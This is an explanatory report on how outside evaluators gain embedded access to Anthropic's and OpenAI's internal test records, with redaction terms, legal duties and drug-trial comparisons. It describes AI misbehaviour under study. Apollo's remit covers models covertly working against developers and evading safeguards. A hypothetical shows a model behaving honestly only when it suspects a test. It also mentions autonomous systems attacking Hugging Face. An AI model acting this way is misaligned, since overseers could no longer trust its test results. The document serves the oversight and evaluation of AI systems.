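The people who found these faults had mostly run the tests themselves or worked from published logs. Neither method gives access to developers' records of tests on their unreleased models. In autumn 2026 two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, began to open some of those records to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company with access to internal systems or records. The developers chose the evaluators and negotiated what each may see and publish.

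Earlier outside testers saw much less. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit focused on AI risks, OpenAI wrote that it had given testers early and near-final versions of its o3 model and reported their findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release come too late, because a developer may use a dangerous model internally long before then. Its main example is OpenAI's autonomous systems attacking the AI company Hugging Face much earlier in development.

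### The agreements of October and November 2026

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that METR's six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto publication. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

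OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. The agreements that followed, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November, give four organisations narrower assignments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for three of them:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
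- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can sample versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records. A second METR assessment, of the monitors themselves, has only preliminary agreement.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they work, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. To Mowshowitz this looks like contract work.

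The fourth organisation is Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The table compares its terms with those of METR at Anthropic and Apollo Research at OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Raw material | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would have | Selected models and saved training versions, evaluation results, flagged behaviour | Raw reasoning from a handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts |
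| Redaction | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto | Nothing based on talks with employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
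| Right to describe the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments but does accept free use of the models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce is also unpaid, but OpenAI covers its computing costs.

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay a report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's September principles for assessors included time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible if the report describes a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but harder to justify if the finding is that a test was badly designed.

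### Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests

Transluce's assignment is the closest of these to reanalysing a trial, because Transluce will examine tests that OpenAI has already run. OpenAI tests its models after their main training for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the way their work is scored). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the review will assess how well those tests capture such behaviour.

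Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices. They can read transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. They can also see raw chains of thought, the text a model generates while working out its answer.

Suppose a test gives a model an impossible task and scores the model as honest if it admits that it failed. In some transcripts, the model's reasoning might show that it admitted failure only after concluding that the task was probably a test. The grader would have applied its rule correctly, so someone who saw only the scores would not notice a problem. A reader of the reasoning would learn that the score is poor evidence of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

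Transluce can follow up on such a suspicion by running some of its own evaluations on the available models. The reanalysts of Study 329 could recode what investigators had written in the 1990s, but they could not ask the patients anything new.

OpenAI still controls who gets access and what they see. It must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for more material. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard, but evaluators can request only what they know exists. A full list of the alignment tests OpenAI has run, with dates and model versions, would help even if most of the contents stayed closed. IQWiG had found only two-thirds of Pfizer's reboxetine trials by searching, and learned of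 the rest from a list Pfizer provided.

The restriction on internal-only models could matter more than the redactions. At least one model in the pilot is internal-only, and if Transluce finds that a test misses deception in that model, it cannot publish the result. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company would know. Researchers can request a trial report from EMA once the agency's procedure on the drug is over, but it is unclear whether Transluce could publish its result once OpenAI released the model.

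Disputes about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the same committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. It is independent of OpenAI's management but is part of the foundation's board. The researchers who wanted the orlistat files could complain to an ombudsman outside EMA, but Transluce has no equivalent.

Transluce itself does not describe the arrangement as employee-like access. It expects a broader assessment in early 2027 and says embedded work cannot replace other forms of public transparency.

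### What redaction did to METR's November report

METR's work at Anthropic has already produced a heavily redacted report on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing Anthropic staff about 15 times and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

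METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a redaction statement. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

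Redactions had mattered less in METR's earlier work. For its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR removed details of a checklist, some background on an interim report and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. METR's Sato wrote that none of this affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said it had noted in the text any redactions important to its conclusions. Redactions probably matter more now because evaluators see more of what a company considers secret. If so, deeper access will produce better-informed conclusions that outsiders are less able to check.

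An evaluator who has read the private documents can still correct the emphasis of a public one. In August, Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR, which had read both versions, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Tamiflu's reviewers found similar differences between journal articles and study reports, but they could publish the reports.

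A British parliamentary committee then tried to see the missing evidence, and its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. White (2026) replied for the company a week later, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it could not provide the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. White did not offer to let the committee read the report in confidence.

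Anthropic has gone further than Roche did in 2010, because it gave the evidence to an outsider who could publish a conclusion. But Anthropic also decides what counts as confidential. EMA makes that decision for published trial reports, and it has accepted very few commercial redactions.

### Critics and the companies' reasons

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. These ties are a real conflict of interest, but METR has still criticised Anthropic in public. In a May review, METR (2026) judged the evidence in one of Anthropic's risk reports inadequate, although it agreed with the conclusion. The objection about authority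 is harder to answer. Medtronic was free to stop sharing its data through YODA, and did, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

OpenAI's critics mainly object that it promised more than it delivered. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

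Those messages could matter as much as the logs. In the paroxetine case, an internal document, not the study report, exposed the company's plan to publish selectively. An evaluation log likewise records what a model did but not why a manager left a test out of a report.

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so his criticism is well informed, but he is in dispute with the company. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz welcomes a voluntary programme with credible partners but insists that it falls short of the pledge.

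Anthropic says it does not simply publish its safety records because some could help malicious actors and some are commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Neither reason applies to everything in a log. A record of a customer-service test is unlikely to help an attacker, and the total number of refusals in a hacking test reveals little about how a company trained its model.

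### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires summaries. Large developers must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from their internal use of such models. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They do not have to publish transcripts. The state exempts the summaries on internal use from its public-records law, so a researcher could not obtain them with the kind of request that gave researchers access to EMA's files.

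The EU goes further, at least on paper. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document the results. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand the documentation and test a model itself. Developers that sign the accompanying Code of Practice agree to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in their reports to the office, and to supply more if asked.

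Five transcripts can show what a test looks like, but they are unlikely to reveal rare faults. If the grader makes a mistake in one run out of 100, five random transcripts have about a 5% chance of including such a run (1 − 0.99⁵). If it makes a mistake in one run out of five, the chance is 67%. The office's power to ask for a larger sample is therefore more valuable than the minimum, if it has staff to read the transcripts.

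OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses one process for both laws. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, when the risk comes from a model evading oversight. Many of the records that Apollo and METR will examine come from earlier, while a model is still in training.

At the federal level, the United States has proposals and voluntary promises. Anthropic and other companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In November Amodei called for legislation that would require outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from developers of the most advanced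 systems. The department could probably demand evaluation logs too, but it might not release them to the public. The FDA long refused to release the study reports it held.

### Which drug routes have an AI equivalent

**Legal requests** worked in Europe because EMA already held the files and was subject to an access law. The Ombudsman could also inspect the reports and test the claim that they contained commercial secrets. The same law covers the European Commission, so a researcher could request the transcripts that developers have sent to its AI Office. The Commission could refuse on commercial or security grounds. Even a successful request would produce only what the office holds, as the Cochrane team found with EMA's incomplete Tamiflu files.

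The biggest difference between the two fields is that a drug company must give regulators a detailed report before it can sell a new drug, while an AI developer can release a model without sending anyone its logs. Some governments do hold logs from tests run by bodies such as UK AISI and CAISI. Requests for those logs may be more likely to succeed, although security exemptions would probably cover the most dangerous tests.

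**Public campaigns** are easier to copy. BMJ could hold Roche to a written promise, and it published the correspondence so that readers could follow the company's excuses. OpenAI's critics can use Altman's September pledge in the same way, and they compared it with the November terms within days. But the Tamiflu campaign took more than three years to obtain the reports, and it concerned a drug that governments were buying in bulk. Governments also buy AI systems and could make access to test records a condition of the contract. IQWiG used similar leverage when it refused to assess reboxetine without a full list of trials.

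**Litigation** made the Study 329 documents public because prosecutors and patients could allege specific harms under existing consumer law. A court can also order an AI developer to produce logs, if the logs still exist. EU law requires a sponsor to keep a trial's master file for at least 25 years. California's five-year rule covers only text that a developer has redacted from a published document, not the transcripts behind it. A clear duty to keep logs would therefore help even before anyone had a right to see them.

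**Routine publication** under Policy 0070 depends on EMA's position as gatekeeper and on a common format for study reports. AI has no such gatekeeper or common format. Public leaderboards come closest to being gatekeepers, since they can refuse to list an agent whose makers withhold its logs. Terminal-Bench already does this when the logs of passing runs are withheld. But a leaderboard cannot require logs from a developer that prefers to publish its own scores, or for tests of an unreleased model.

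AI developers have come closest to adopting **controlled access**. YODA works because Johnson & Johnson lets Yale decide on requests for the listed trials, and any researcher with a suitable institution can apply. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so a critic whom neither company trusts has nowhere to apply. But those evaluators can examine unreleased products and ask for further tests, while YODA researchers receive only a finished dataset. An independent body that chose the evaluators, under terms the developer could not cancel at short notice, would combine the advantages of both.

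### Where the comparison breaks down

A published test question can end up in the next model's training data, whereas publishing a trial record does not change how the next patient responds to the drug. The risk that models will train on test questions justifies keeping some questions private while a test is in use. It is a weaker reason to withhold transcripts from tests that the developer has retired, or to stop researchers from reading transcripts from current tests on a secure system.

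Hazardous information in AI evaluation logs is harder to protect than patients' privacy in trial data. A company can replace a patient's exact age with an age range and leave most of the record usable. But if a transcript contains working instructions for an attack, removing the crucial step also removes the evidence of whether the model got it right, so someone with the right expertise has to read the original under secure conditions.

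The commercial argument for secrecy is also stronger in AI. The trial reports that the Ombudsman's staff inspected contained no trade secrets, and patents and data exclusivity also protect drug companies. A model's raw reasoning has no comparable protection, and a competitor could use thousands of examples of it to train its own model. This risk supports a ban on downloading and a contract against commercial use, but it does not justify withholding scores, error counts or grading rules, which would be of little use for training.

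Delay is a bigger problem for AI logs than it was for Tamiflu's reports. Developers replace their models within months, whereas Tamiflu was still in use when its full reports finally went online. If an AI log took as long to obtain as most of Doshi and Jefferson's files from EMA, it would often arrive after the developer had replaced the model. Old logs would still be of some use, because developers reuse tests and graders, and a faulty grader can distort the scores of several generations of models. But anyone who wants to influence the decision to release a model needs an agreement on access before testing begins.

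Outsiders can partly make up for this by rerunning tests, many of which don't require the developer's records once a model is released. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, made a related point, listing repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Outsiders need the developer's help to rerun tests on models that are still in training or used only inside the company. A rerun also cannot show what happened the first time, such as whether the developer dropped an awkward result.

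### Sorting 10,000 transcripts

A hypothetical example shows how release at several levels might work. A developer tests whether its new model can break into computer systems. The model attempts each of 200 tasks 50 times, which produces 10,000 transcripts.

The developer and an outside evaluator sort the tasks together. Forty are simple practice puzzles that the developer will not use again, so their 2,000 transcripts can be public, without the raw reasoning. Another 120 are harmless but still in use, and their 6,000 transcripts go to approved researchers on a secure system. The last 40 involve unfixed flaws in real software, and evaluators may read the 2,000 transcripts from these tasks only at the developer's office.

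The developer also publishes a table with one row for each of the 10,000 runs. Each row gives the settings, the score, any technical error and a code for the task, but no transcript text. Anyone can use the table to recalculate the model's headline success rate of 12% (1,200 runs).

The table does not show that the grader counted refusals as failures, as one did in a UK AISI study. Readers can find this out from the transcripts, but their conclusions depend on which transcripts they read.

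| Level of release | Runs | Successes | Refusals | Reported score | Score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 2,000 | 400 | 100 | 20% | 21% |
| Controlled access | 6,000 | 720 | 600 | 12% | 13% |
| On site | 2,000 | 80 | 1,200 | 4% | 10% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,200 | 1,900 | 12% | 15% |

A member of the public would find few refusals and could reasonably conclude that they hardly matter. Approved researchers would find more, and could also check whether the tasks and answer keys are sound. Only the on-site evaluators would learn that the model refused most of the dangerous tasks and that, when it tried, it succeeded two and a half times as often as reported. Releasing the safest transcripts first would therefore falsely reassure outsiders.

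The evaluators can find this by reading a random sample of 300 of the 2,000 on-site transcripts. If 180 are refusals, they can estimate the refusal rate at 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 65%. A sample of that size would also have about a 96% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of runs. The evaluators must draw the sample themselves, because a developer could choose unremarkable transcripts.

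They can then publish the refusal rate and the corrected score, because neither contains anything an attacker could use. A redaction rule for this test should protect the details of the flaws but allow totals like these to be published. If the developer removed the totals too, the evaluators would need the right to state that they had found a serious error but could not disclose its size.

The developer could still alter the logs before the evaluators arrive. To make such changes detectable, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of each file on the day of the test. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The evaluators could recompute the codes and compare them with the published ones. This would expose later edits, but not a run that the developer had left off the list from the start.

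The corrected score of 10% on the dangerous tasks is uncertain because the model may have refused the tasks it would have found easiest, or the ones it could not do. To find out, the evaluators would have to rerun the 1,200 refused attempts on a version of the model trained not to refuse. If the model is unreleased, only the developer can supply that version.
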